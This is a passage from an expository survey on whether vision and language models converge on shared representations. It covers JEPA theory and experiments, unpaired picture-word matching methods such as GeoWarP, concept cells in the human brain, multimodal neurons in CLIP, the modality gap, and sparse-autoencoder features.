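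The check shows that real text and images can lead to similar arrangements, but it doesn't test the conditions of the proof. Similar colours occur together in images because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same surface, where shading changes gradually. The words "red" and "orange" have similar embeddings because people use them in similar sentences. These are different kinds of event, with no one-to-one match between them. Colour is also an unusually easy case, since it varies smoothly and three numbers describe it almost completely. A dog has a shape, a way of moving and a role in people's lives, and no agreed space like CIELAB captures how dogs differ from everything else.

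### Learning from two observations of one scene

Balestriero and LeCun study a different kind of learner, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). It learns only from pairs of related inputs and is trained to make one input's embedding predictable from the other's. In their version, training brings the two embeddings close together. Giving every input the same embedding would achieve this perfectly, so training must also force the embeddings to spread out. One way is whitening, which requires the embeddings to average zero and vary equally in all directions.

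They call a pair a good view if it consists of two observations of the same scene, such as two photographs or two people's descriptions. A bad view is a pair of altered copies or parts of one observation, such as two crops of one photograph or two versions of a caption with different words missing. Two people's descriptions share little except the scene, while two versions of "my puppy has dug up the tulips again" also share a writer's choice of words. A model trained on pairs of altered captions may use part of its embedding to represent the wording, which has no counterpart in a photograph.

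Their Platonic Representation Theorem concerns models trained separately on different kinds of data. Suppose every observation identifies one state of the world, and related pairs connect the same states equally often in text and in images. Then the two models have the same problem to solve, except that the inputs are labeled differently. Any assignment of embeddings to photographs would do equally well for the matching captions, so the best solution for one model is also the best for the other. If that solution is unique except for rotation (including reflection), the two models' embeddings must be the same up to one rotation.

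The counts for dogs, leashes and jellyfish also illustrate this if we treat the nearby pairs as related pairs. If each embedding is a single number, the best solution under whitening puts both dog and leash at 2 and jellyfish at −0.5. The only "rotation" in one dimension is a change of sign, so a second model would learn either the same numbers or −2, −2 and 0.5.

With two numbers per embedding, the best solution is different:

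| | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 | 2.24 |
| Leash | 2 | −2.24 |
| Jellyfish | −0.5 | 0 |

The dog is now closer to the jellyfish (3.4) than to the leash (4.5), whereas in the PMI solution it was closer to the leash (1.8) than to the jellyfish (2.6). Whitening stretches the weak contrast between dogs and leashes until it varies as much as the strong contrast between both of them and jellyfish. The effect is extreme because this world has only three states, but it shows that the two objectives lead to different arrangements of the same world. Both proofs guarantee agreement only between models that share a training objective, while the Platonic hypothesis also predicts convergence between models trained with different objectives.

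Balestriero and LeCun extend the theorem to scenes with many possible descriptions. With good views, the best solution ignores differences in wording. This fixes one of the two failures of Huh and colleagues' proof, but the other remains because each description must still identify a single scene. They also prove an upper limit on how much the models can disagree when their related pairs differ. The limit grows with the difference between the pairs, and is smaller when a clear gap separates the directions the embedding keeps from those it leaves out. In 300 randomly generated worlds, the disagreement never exceeded 18% of the limit.

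### Next-word prediction as a bad view

Balestriero and LeCun argue that ordinary language models resemble JEPAs with bad views. Let h be the model's embedding of the text so far, and let each word v in the vocabulary have a fixed list of numbers w(v). If the next word is y, the model's error is

−h · w(y) + log Σ exp(h · w(v))

where the sum runs over all words v. Reducing the first term brings h into line with the word that comes next, and the second term prevents h from matching every word equally well. The related pair is therefore the beginning of a document and its continuation, which share a writer and a style as well as a subject.

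Even perfect training on this objective determines h only up to an invertible linear map. Two ideal language models could therefore have representations that translate perfectly into each other but differ in similarity structure. The objective alone also gives no reason to expect either model's distances to match a vision model's.

Balestriero and LeCun also expect models trained on next-word prediction to use part of the embedding for wording and style, which would make the embedding less similar to a vision model's. They present this as a prediction to test because their theorem about bad views does not strictly apply to language models.

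### The assumptions and the experiments

None of their experiments satisfies all the conditions of the theorem.

| Assumption | In the experiments |
|---|---|
| The world has a finite number of states | An idealisation |
| Every observation identifies one state | Captions leave out much of what a picture shows |
| Related pairs connect the same states equally often in text and images | Good views for text, but mostly crops of one photograph for images |
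| Both models have the same objective and embeddings of the same length | Most comparisons use DINOv2, which has a different objective and sometimes longer embeddings |
| Training brings the two embeddings together directly, without a separate predictor | True of the JEPAs that they train |
| Training finds the best possible solution with unlimited data | Data are finite, and some training runs collapsed |
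| The best solution is unique up to rotation | Proved for whitening, assumed for the objective they use |

The argument depends mainly on the last assumption, because two models can solve a problem perfectly and still disagree if it has several equally good solutions that are not rotations of one another. Balestriero and LeCun prove uniqueness for whitening, provided there is a gap between the last direction that the embedding keeps and the next one. But they train their models with LeJEPA, which pushes the embeddings towards a bell-shaped distribution that is the same in every direction. They have no proof of uniqueness for this objective, and the embeddings of a world with finitely many states cannot match that distribution exactly. The experiments therefore test whether guidance based on the theory works outside the conditions of the proof.

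### Human captions and video frames

The cleanest comparison uses 29,000 photographs from Flickr, each with five captions written by people. Balestriero and LeCun trained the same small text network in three ways and compared each version with DINOv2 on 1,000 other photographs. The mutual nearest-neighbour score (k = 10) was 0.232 with good views, 0.132 with bad views and 0.122 with next-word prediction. Giving the next-word model two captions of the same photograph together raised its score only to 0.132, so the gain with good views comes mainly from how the JEPA uses the pairs. They tuned the settings only for the good-view model, but the gap is large.

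With short videos, they could also give an image model good views by pairing different frames of the same clip. The score was 0.067 when both models had good views, 0.059 when only the text model did, 0.043 when only the image model did, and 0.039 when neither did. Good views for either model raised the score, but good views for the text model raised it much more.

DINOv2, which learned from crops of single photographs, did not follow this pattern. It agreed more with the image model trained on crops (0.144) than with the one trained on different frames (0.132). This fits the theorem, which ties agreement to having the same related pairs. A higher score therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is closer to reality, since two models can agree because they have the same shortcomings.

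### A small text model against Qwen2.5-72B

Balestriero and LeCun then trained a text model with 109 million parameters on texts from 940 million web images. They tested it on the 1,024 Wikipedia pictures that Huh and colleagues had used, again with DINOv2 and k = 10.

| Text model | Score |
|---|---|
| JEPA with good views, 109 million parameters | 0.184 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, 72 billion parameters | 0.154 |
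| Llama-3-70B, 70 billion parameters | 0.151 |
| Next-word prediction, 109 million parameters, same texts as the JEPA | 0.111 |
| JEPA with bad views, 109 million parameters, same texts | 0.088 |

The small model also led on 5,000 pictures from COCO and when agreement was measured with CKA. Using a larger model or more text is therefore not the only way to raise agreement with vision models.

The 0.184 is an average of three training runs. A fourth run, which doubled the weight of the term that spreads out the embeddings, scored 0.121, well below Qwen2.5-72B. After seeing this result, Balestriero and LeCun kept the lower weight for the remaining runs, so they chose the setting partly by its benchmark score. The average of all four runs is 0.168, which is still the highest in the comparison but by a smaller margin.

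They also report that training on good views takes 42 times fewer samples than next-word prediction. A good-view model reached 0.109 after 21.6 million samples, while a next-word model of the same size reached 0.111 after 900 million. Each good-view sample contains three texts, so the reduction in text is 14-fold. They did not test the next-word model earlier in its training, so the true reduction is smaller if that model came close to 0.11 before 900 million samples.

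Another experiment tests more directly whether the agreement is a rotation. Balestriero and LeCun trained a language model to reconstruct captions from a text JEPA's embeddings, using text alone. They then fitted a rotation on 30,000 captioned Flickr photographs and used it to map embeddings of new pictures into the text space. (They also report finding such a rotation without any image-caption pairs.) The system could describe the pictures, although none of its networks had been trained to match images with text. They judged the descriptions by CIDEr, which measures how closely the wording matches that of human captions, with higher scores being better.

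| Map fitted on Flickr | New Flickr pictures | COCO pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.504 | 0.802 |
| Any linear map | 0.531 | 0.635 |

The freer map did slightly better than the rotation on the collection it was fitted on but much worse on the other one. If the two spaces were merely translatable, there would be little reason to expect the rotation to do better on a new collection. The result suggests that the spaces also share a good deal of similarity structure, although the rotation may have done better partly because it is less prone to overfitting.

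### Who wrote the training texts

The large text model never processed an image, but most of its training texts came from a system that did. Each web image came with three texts. One was its alt-text, the short description that accompanies an image on a web page. The captioning model LLaVA generated the other two after processing the image through the joint model CLIP.

The training texts therefore contain information that CLIP and LLaVA extracted from the pictures. Suppose the alt-text is "Rex on his first holiday" and the generated caption is "a brown dog running along a beach". Training on good views brings the two embeddings together, so the text model learns to connect a phrase that doesn't describe the dog's appearance with a description of the picture. The text model's agreement with DINOv2 therefore comes partly from what it learned, through text, from another vision system.

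Balestriero and LeCun say their main caveat is where the good views come from. They measured the effect of this source with a smaller model that has 33 million parameters. The scores are for the Wikipedia pictures.

| Training texts | Number of images | Good views | Bad views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alt-text and two generated captions | 50 million | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| Two generated captions only | 50 million | 0.096 | 0.092 |
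| Alt-text, without any image captioner | 2.24 million | 0.060 | 0.055 |

In the last row, the good views paired each alt-text with a paraphrase by a language model that had no access to the image. Adding the generated captions instead, on the same number of images, gave a score of 0.107. Good views improved the score only slightly without the captioner, and they also made little difference when both texts came from the captioner. The large gain appeared when training connected alt-texts with generated captions, which fits the idea that the model learns what the things named in alt-texts look like.

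The text also mattered. With bad views and 50 million images, alt-texts alone scored 0.056 and generated captions scored 0.092. The lead over Qwen2.5-72B therefore doesn't show that a model can reach this level of agreement by learning from language apart from vision. The comparison with the next-word model is fairer because both models had the same texts. It supports the narrower claim that the training objective matters.

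A paraphrase is also a poor substitute for a second observation, because it can't add anything the first text left out. The Flickr experiment, which used no generated text, is a better test of good views, and they raised the score considerably. But people wrote the captions while looking at the photographs, and the researchers used the photographs to group the captions. In ordinary documents, nothing marks a letter about a lost dog and a neighbour's note about a stray as descriptions of the same animal. A language-only model would have to work that out from the text before it could learn from good views in the theorem's sense.

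## Matching pictures to words without any labelled pairs

Nearly every comparison so far relied on knowing which words belong to which pictures. A stricter test withholds all such pairs. The researcher has groups of pictures and a list of words, and must work out which group goes with "dog" using only the distances between the groups and the distances between the words. This can work only if the right pairing fits better than every wrong one, so even agreement well above chance may not be enough.

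### A search for the best fit

Suppose there are n groups of pictures and n words. Let X(i, j) be the distance between groups i and j in the vision model, and Y(k, l) the distance between words k and l in the language model. An assignment π gives each group i a word π(i) and uses every word once. Its mismatch is

D(π) = Σ [X(i, j) − Y(π(i), π(j))]²

where the sum runs over all pairs of groups. The task is to find the assignment with the smallest mismatch. Mathematicians call this a quadratic assignment problem, because the cost depends on two choices at a time. Whether "dog" suits a group of pictures depends on which groups received "wolf" and "cat".

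Take four categories with these invented distances:

| Pair | Between pictures | Between words |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and wolf | 2 | 3 |
| Dog and cat | 5 | 4 |
| Wolf and cat | 6 | 6 |
| Car and any animal | 9 | 9 |

The correct assignment has a mismatch of (2 − 3)² + (5 − 4)² = 2. Swapping the words "dog" and "wolf" raises the mismatch to 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, because the distance of 5 between dog and cat pictures is then compared with the 6 between "wolf" and "cat", and the 6 between wolf and cat pictures with the 4 between "dog" and "cat". Any assignment that gives the car pictures an animal's name has a mismatch of at least 60.

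The car is therefore easy to identify, but only the distances to the cat distinguish the dog from the wolf. If the vision model placed dogs 6 from cats and wolves 5 from cats, the swapped assignment would score 2 and the correct one 6. If it placed both 5.5 from cats, the two assignments would tie, and no search method could determine which was correct.

The search is also hard. Four categories allow 24 assignments, ten allow about 3.6 million, and a hundred allow about 10¹⁵⁸. No known fast method always finds the best assignment. Many practical methods start from a guess and improve it step by step, so they can get stuck on a wrong assignment that no small change improves.

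### Success with ten categories

Researchers had already matched words across languages without a dictionary by relying on similarities in how the two vocabularies are arranged. Li and colleagues tried three such methods on pictures and words. All three failed, either because the two arrangements were too different or because the searches got stuck.

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, separated these explanations by starting with sets small enough to check every possible matching. They used CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, two collections of photographs with the same ten categories, six of animals (including dogs) and four of vehicles. For each category, they averaged a vision model's embeddings of the photographs and a language model's embeddings of several short texts containing the category's name. They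 calculated the mismatch for every possible matching of the ten image averages to the ten text averages, and repeated the test 20 times, each with a different random half of the photographs.

They tested 32 vision models and 27 language models. Most combinations did better than the 10% expected by chance, and the DINOv2 models did best on average. Larger models were not consistently easier to match, and how a vision model was trained mattered more than its size. The table gives the average share of CIFAR-10 categories matched to the right word, using the largest version of each vision model.

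| Vision model | With all-mpnet-base-v2 | With All-Roberta-large-v1 |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (no labels) | 69.5% | 100% |
| DeiT (human labels) | 28.5% | 59% |
| CLIP (images with captions) | 20.5% | 47% |

An assignment that separated animals from vehicles but was random within each group would get two of the ten categories right on average, or 20%. CLIP with all-mpnet-base-v2 does no better. DINOv2's perfect score requires much finer agreement, including the right names for all six kinds of animal.

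The search always found the best-fitting assignment here, so the errors in the table come from differences between the models' similarity structures. CLIP's low scores are surprising because it is the only one of the three vision models that learned from text. However, a model can learn to match pictures with captions without arranging the pictures in the same way as the captions.

The choice of photographs also matters. DINOv2's 69.5% had a standard deviation of 24 points across the random halves, even though the models and categories stayed the same. Small changes in the averages can evidently make a wrong assignment fit best, as in the dog and wolf example.

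Schnaus and colleagues also tried common step-by-step methods on the combination that scored 100%. Two of them never found the best assignment in 20 attempts and got only 34% and 38% of the categories right. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that two structures differ. Inadequate search may explain why Li and colleagues' earlier attempts failed, although they used other methods and far more categories.

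Part of the agreement may come from simple visual cues. In a separate test with captioned pictures, even raw pixel values agreed better with a language model's embeddings when each picture was paired with its own caption than when the pairs were shuffled. Schnaus and colleagues suggest that animals often appear against similar backgrounds, such as green landscapes. Grass in the background could help separate horses from ships, but it is unlikely to explain all ten correct names.

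### More categories, and groups that nobody sorted

For larger problems, Schnaus and colleagues used CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, which have 100 categories each. For each problem size, they chose the ten sets of categories on which the two models' distances agreed best under the correct pairing, rather than sets at random. Accuracy was high for small sets and often stayed high below about 40 categories, but it fell as the sets grew. CLIP did best at most sizes, while DINOv2's accuracy fell most sharply on CIFAR-100.

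This selection uses the labelled pairs that the matching is supposed to do without. The results show that some fairly large sets of categories have matching structures, but someone without the pairs would not know which sets to choose. The fall also has more than one cause, because adding categories brings finer distinctions and more near-ties, like the one between dog and wolf, and also makes the search less reliable. The researchers' own method could prove that it had found the best assignment only up to 40 categories.

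Another experiment did not use the human sorting of the photographs. The k-means algorithm divided the CIFAR-10 pictures into ten clusters by their embeddings, and the researchers matched the centres of the clusters to the ten words. Each picture then received the word matched to its cluster. With DINOv2 as the vision model, 51% of the pictures received the correct word when the language model was All-Roberta-large-v1, and 37% when it was all-mpnet-base-v2.

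For DeiT and All-Roberta-large-v1, the figure was 45%, but assigning the words correctly to the same clusters would have given 85%. Most of the loss therefore came from naming the clusters rather than forming them. The vision model had grouped most of the pictures sensibly without the words, but the distances between the groups were not always enough to match each group to its name.

### Matching whole collections

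Meanwhile, researchers had extended word-to-word methods to whole texts. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presented vec2vec, which translates embeddings from one text model into those of another without paired examples. One network is trained to transform the first model's embeddings so that they are indistinguishable from the other model's real embeddings, while a second network is trained to tell the two apart.

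The vec2vec result is mostly about matching one text model to another. Two text models can process the same kinds of sentences, so success in matching them is little evidence of whether language and vision match. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (October 2026), which Schnaus wrote with Phillip Isola and others, reports that vec2vec was generally close to chance on pictures and captions.

The paper introduces a method called GeoWarP that doesn't need categories. It first divides samples of the picture and caption embeddings into 30 clusters each and matches the cluster centres by solving a quadratic assignment problem. It repeats this with 30 different samples and combines the results into a rough correspondence, which it uses to fit a first rotation. It then alternates between matching individual pictures with captions under the current rotation and refitting the rotation to those matches.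 Most of the individual matches may be wrong, but they can still improve the rotation if they connect roughly the right kinds of picture and text.

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* includes a proof that the average and spread of two whitened sets of embeddings cannot determine the rotation between them, because rotating a whitened set changes neither. Any information about the rotation must come from more detailed features, such as an uneven arrangement of clusters.

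The researchers tested 21 combinations of seven vision models and three language models on COCO. They fitted the rotation on pictures from one part of the collection and captions from another, so the data contained no true pairs for the method to recover. They then measured the share of captions that lay closer to a picture than its own caption did. This share is 0 for a perfect match and averages 0.5 for a random one.

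GeoWarP averaged 0.154, against 0.223 for a simpler relative of vec2vec. At 0.154, about 154 of 1,000 captions would lie closer to the picture than the right one. This is far better than chance, but not nearly precise enough to find the right caption for a particular dog. CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs, scored 0.0006.

GeoWarP also used the rotation to classify pictures by finding the nearest category name. On average, the nearest name was right for 47% of CIFAR-10 pictures. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, the right name was among the five nearest for 30% and 27% of pictures, compared with 5% by chance. The combination of models that had labelled 37% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly with k-means now labelled 69% correctly, even though GeoWarP had not used CIFAR-10 to fit the rotation.

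The match was better for models with higher CKA scores, which supports the idea that the method works because the models share similarity structure. But calculating CKA requires pairs, so a researcher without them can't use it to predict whether a match is likely to succeed. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* describes this as an open problem.

### The small text model on the same benchmark

Balestriero and LeCun applied GeoWarP to the text models from their work on JEPAs. They kept its code and settings, used DINOv2 as the vision model, and fitted each rotation on separate halves of COCO. The second column gives the average share of the 40,504 captions that were closer to a picture than its own caption. In the last two columns, a picture counts as correct if the right name is among the five nearest names.

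| Text model | Captions closer than the right one | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA with good views, 109 million parameters | 0.018 | 86.0% | 67.2% | 64.4% |
| JEPA with bad views, same texts | 0.026 | 78.1% | 55.3% | 46.7% |
| Next-word prediction, same texts | 0.287 | 25.5% | 19.9% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, 8 billion parameters | 0.018 | 83.4% | 61.7% | 47.6% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.043 | 70.2% | 45.6% | 45.4% |
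| CLIP's text model | 0.006 | 84.0% | 67.0% | 68.7% |

The JEPA scored 64.4% on ImageNet-100. The best result in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, across five experimental settings and language models with up to 8 billion parameters, was 56%. Under the same conditions as the JEPA, Qwen3-8B reached 47.6%, almost 17 points lower. On the COCO captions themselves, however, the two models tied. A share of 0.018 still means that about 730 captions are closer to the average picture than the right caption is.

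Good views improved the ImageNet-100 result by almost 18 points over bad views. Next-word prediction on the same texts failed in half of its runs. Qwen3-8B also learned by predicting the next word and did well, so the objective does not make blind matching impossible. The small model's texts or size may not have been enough for that objective.

The JEPA's success relies partly on paired data, since most of its training texts came from the captioner that used CLIP. Balestriero and LeCun also note that all-mpnet-base-v2 learned from a billion pairs of sentences, including captions from COCO and Flickr. GeoWarP itself uses no picture-text pairs, but these text models had already learned from texts that describe pictures.

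A smaller test on Flickr gave much less stable results. With about 15,000 pictures and the captions of 15,000 others, only the good-view JEPAs did clearly better than chance. The larger one ranked the exact caption first for 16% of 1,000 test pictures, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between runs. CLIP's text model and the other alternatives reached at most 0.3%, compared with 0.1% by chance.

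Because results vary between runs, someone with no labels needs another way to choose among them. GeoWarP's own measure of fit needs no pairs, and choosing the run with the best fit gave the best of five results in all six tests of good-view JEPAs on Flickr. The best fit can still be wrong, as the results for CLIP on CIFAR-10 show.

### How close this comes to the unlabelled photographs

The experiments do without the labelled pairs that Bender and Koller's challenge rules out, but people still prepare much of the material.

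In the ten-category tests, people supply ten names that are known to fit the ten groups of pictures, so the system doesn't have to pick "dog" out of a whole vocabulary or recognize that "freedom" has no matching group. People also sort the photographs before the researchers average them, except in the k-means test, where the researchers still set the number of clusters to ten. For ImageNet-100, Schnaus and colleagues added a dictionary definition to each name because this improved the results. A definition may mention what a thing looks like, which gives the language model more information than the name alone.

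GeoWarP can fit its rotation without sorted photographs or a list of names, but it needs text about the same sort of scenes as the pictures. COCO's captions describe what is visible. When the researchers matched COCO pictures with captions from a different dataset, the average share of closer captions rose from 0.154 to 0.236. This match was worse but still well above chance, so the pictures and captions don't have to come from the same collection. However, the second dataset also consisted of careful descriptions of pictures, and the researchers acknowledge that much web text doesn't describe visual scenes.

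These results weaken the claim that unpaired text and photographs contain nothing that could link "dog" to pictures of dogs. With suitable data, the link can be recovered solely from how the words and the pictures are each arranged. A defender of Bender and Koller could object that their system only trains on each kind of data and never searches for a match between them. But a programmer can add that search without knowing which pictures show dogs, so adding it does not supply the missing labels.

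The challenge also requires more than recognising a category. To say how many dogs in a picture are jumping, a system has to distinguish individual animals and what each is doing, which none of these experiments tests. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* also used its rotation to generate pictures from captions. Without pairs, the pictures often showed the right kind of scene but missed fine details.

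A few labelled pairs help considerably. In one comparison using DINOv2 and Qwen3-8B, GeoWarP with 20 pairs performed at least as well as five of seven other methods did with 1,000. The two sets of embeddings therefore already contained most of the information needed for a coarse match. In the example with four categories, a single labelled photograph of a dog would rule out the swap with the wolf.

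## Neurons and features that respond to a thing both seen and named

The matching experiments compare whole arrangements of pictures and words, which can match even if no single part of either model represents dogs. More direct evidence of a unified concept would be one neuron, or one direction in a model's internal space, that becomes active both for a picture of a dog and for the word "dog", and that affects what the system does. Recording its activity can show only that it correlates with pictures and mentions of dogs, so researchers have to change the activity and measure how the system's behavior changes.

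Two separately trained models share no neurons, so most of this evidence comes from systems that process both pictures and words, including the human brain.

### Cells that respond to a face and a name

*Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reports the best-known examples, which come from eight patients with severe epilepsy. Doctors had placed electrodes deep in the patients' brains to find where their seizures began, which let the researchers record from the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory. In a first session, each patient looked at about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. The researchers then showed three to eight views of whatever had produced a response.

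The electrodes picked up 993 units, each either a single cell or a few neighbouring cells that the recording could not separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, typically to fewer than 3% of the pictures. Fifty-one units responded to very different pictures of the same thing. Most of these responded to people, but five responded to animals (spiders, seals and horses).

One cell responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and her written name, but not to other people dressed as Catwoman. The researchers presented written names in 18 of the 21 sessions, and eight of the 132 responsive units responded to one person or thing and its name but to no other name. Another unit responded to the Sydney Opera House, the words "Sydney Opera" and pictures of the Baha'i Temple. The patient had mistaken the temple for the opera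 house, which may explain the response, although the two buildings also look somewhat alike.

A written name is also seen, but *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes a later experiment with spoken names, in which one cell responded to pictures of Oprah Winfrey and to her name both written and spoken. The cell also responded, more weakly, to the actress Whoopi Goldberg. Cells that respond to both picture and name are not very rare among selective cells. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports that 86 of 314 units that responded to exactly one picture also responded to the matching written name.

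Researchers now call these concept cells, but Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not claim that each concept has its own cell. Some units responded to two different people. A session could also test only a tiny part of what a patient knew, so if each cell responded to just one thing, the researchers would hardly ever have found that thing. Each cell probably responds to several things and shares each of them with many other cells.

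These cells also respond to what a person is doing with a concept. In *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021) recorded 61 of them in twelve patients who were comparing pictures. Thirty-three responded to a picture of something else if the task required a comparison with the cell's preferred concept. A cell for dogs, for example, would fire when the patient looked at a cat and had to compare it with a dog. This links the activity to thinking about dogs more closely than a response to pictures alone would, but the link is still a correlation because the researchers recorded the cells without altering their activity.

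### The apple labelled "iPod"

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) reported similar neurons in the joint model CLIP. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him, spiders, and pictures of the word "spider". Another responds to dogs and counts as evidence for categories such as Siberian husky and cocker spaniel in a simple classifier built on CLIP. The researchers could interpret 76% of a sample of 50 neurons from the same layer.

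The words in these tests appeared in the images. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, and the researchers studied the image network, which had learned to recognise written words by their shape. The Spider-Man neuron therefore responds to two kinds of image and receives no input from the text network. An older image classifier had a neuron for faces that did not respond significantly to drawings of faces or to written words. Goh and colleagues suggest that training with captions gave CLIP's image network its more abstract features.

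They also caution against calling these "concept neurons". The neurons also respond to associated things (a neuron for Barack Obama responds to Michelle Obama), and most people have no dedicated neuron. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* reports that CLIP can often tell that a photograph shows San Francisco, although the researchers found no San Francisco neuron. The absence of a single dog neuron would therefore be weak evidence that a model has no representation of dogs, since a combination of neurons could represent them.

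In one small experiment, researchers gave CLIP a blank image and artificially raised the activity of a neuron associated with an emotion. The image's match score with the corresponding emotion word rose. This is a causal test, but it covered only emotion neurons in the last layer of the image network.

CLIP's response to written words also causes errors. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* shows an apple with a handwritten "iPod" label, which CLIP classified as an iPod. CLIP's top category for a photograph of a chihuahua was "chihuahua", at 17.5%. With "pizza" written across the picture eight times, "pizza" rose to 83.7% and "chihuahua" fell to 1.5%. Words that are only associated with a category can also cause errors. Adding "meow" to 1,000 test pictures made "Siamese cat" the top category in 46.5% of them.

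These tests change the picture but not the neurons, so they show that written words affect the answer but not which neurons are responsible. They also show that responding to both a word and the object it names is not enough for a unified concept. A person who sees a dog wearing a sign that says "pizza" can distinguish the animal from the word on the sign. Goh and colleagues compare CLIP's errors with the Stroop effect, in which people take longer to name the colour of a word's letters when the word names a different colour, such as "green" written in red. People still mostly get the colour right, whereas CLIP often doesn't.

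The failure is partly due to the answer options CLIP is given. Neither "apple" nor "iPod" fully describes an apple with a label on it, and better-worded options greatly reduced such errors in later informal tests. CLIP's embedding therefore seems to represent both the fruit and the label, even when the label has more influence on which of two short names CLIP chooses.

### Separate regions for pictures and captions

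CLIP learns to bring each picture close to its caption, so one might expect pictures of dogs and sentences about dogs to share a region of its space. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, found instead that all the pictures lie in one region and all the texts in another. They called this the modality gap and measured it as the difference between the two averages:

Δ = (1/n) Σ xᵢ − (1/n) Σ yᵢ

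where xᵢ is the embedding of picture i and yᵢ that of its caption. CLIP scales every embedding to length 1, so two embeddings can be at most 2 apart. For 5,000 captioned pictures, the gap was 0.82.

CLIP can find the right caption despite the gap. Suppose a photograph of a dog has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with "a dog", 0.15 with "a car" and 0.70 with a photograph of a cat (invented numbers). CLIP picks "a dog" over "a car", even though the dog photograph is much closer to the cat photograph than to either caption.

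The gap between CLIP's image and text representations exists before training. A network with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, and different random weights give different cones. Liang and colleagues found this even when the networks received the same data, so a gap can appear without any difference between pictures and words. CLIP starts with two networks and therefore two cones, and its contrastive training keeps them apart.

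Later papers dispute what causes the modality gap. In a simulation, *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) removed the previously proposed causes, still found a gap after training, and attributes it to contrastive training itself. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other possible causes, including too little training and captions that leave out much of the picture. It also notes that closing the gap after training can make a model perform worse. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) reports that the gap remains common in contrastive multimodal models.

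The gap between CLIP's image and text embeddings does not, on its own, show that CLIP has one concept of a dog for pictures and another for text. Shifting every caption embedding by the same vector would leave the distances among captions unchanged. Two sets of embeddings can therefore have the same arrangement but lie far apart, and CKA and Procrustes would still score them as identical. The gap does show that a model can connect a picture of a dog with the word "dog" without giving them nearly the same embedding.

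### From neurons to features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore increasingly look for features, which are directions in a model's space that can involve many neurons. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a long list of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, and rebuilds each embedding a from just a few of them:

a ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

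The numbers z show how active each feature is, and most of them are zero for any one input.

The best-known case is the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic described in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). They trained a sparse autoencoder on the internal states of Claude 3 Sonnet, a joint model, while it processed text. One feature was active for mentions of the bridge and also for photographs of it. When the researchers raised the feature's activation far above its normal level, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. But Claude had learned from both text and images, so the case does not show that such a feature would form in a model trained on only one of them.

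Shared features are much harder to find in models that match pictures with text. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained sparse autoencoders on 600,000 embeddings of pictures and captions from CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2. For each feature, they calculated a modality score:

average activity for pictures / (average activity for pictures + average activity for text)

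A score of 1 means that only pictures activate the feature, 0 means that only text does, and 0.5 means that both do equally. In all four models, almost all features responded only to pictures or only to text.

Many of these features nevertheless come in pairs. One might be active for pictures of dogs and another for captions about dogs, with the two pointing in similar directions. The model could then connect dogs in pictures with "dog" in captions through two linked features instead of one shared feature. Papadimitriou and colleagues measure this link with a bridge score, which is the average product of the two features' activities across matching pictures and captions, multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the features.

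Some of this division may come from the method. A sparse autoencoder is designed to use few features at a time, so if the directions for dogs in pictures and in text differ slightly, it may learn one feature for each instead of a shared feature with a correction. The features also vary between training runs. Across five random starts on SigLIP 2, the average similarity between the lists of 4,096 features was 0.16, but it was 0.92 for the 512 most active features, which carried about 99% of the total activity. Common features are therefore fairly reliable, but a rare one, perhaps for a single breed of dog, could be an artifact of one run.

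*When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) points out that most such studies analyse pictures and text only after the autoencoder is trained. It instead imposes structure on the visual features during training, which also made features more consistent between pictures and text. If so, the number of shared features researchers find depends partly on how they train the autoencoder. Evidence from models that feed images into a language model is more favourable but less exact. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) compares features qualitatively in LLaVA and reports overlap between those for pictures and text about the same thing.

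All of these comparisons between pictures and text are correlational. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, instead tested causation. They gave a joint model an empty image, activated a single feature in its vision network, and asked the language model what it "sees". If the model then describes a dog, activating that feature can cause it to talk about dogs. Larger language models explained the features better. The experiment shows that a visual feature can affect what the model says, but not that the same feature responds to both pictures and text. The model also learned this link from images paired with text.

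### Pictures inside a language-only model

A language model that has never processed an image offers a stricter test. In *Multimodal Neurons in Text-Only Transformers* (2023), Schwettmann and colleagues connected such a model to a vision model trained without labels. They left the language model unchanged and trained only a linear map between the two, much as Merullo and colleagues had done.

The translation from picture to words happened inside the language model rather than in the map. The map's output could not yet be read as words about the picture, so a picture of a dog did not become something close to the embedding of "dog" at that stage. Deeper in the model, certain neurons responded to particular visual content and made the corresponding words more likely. Changing these neurons changed the captions, which shows that the neurons helped produce them.

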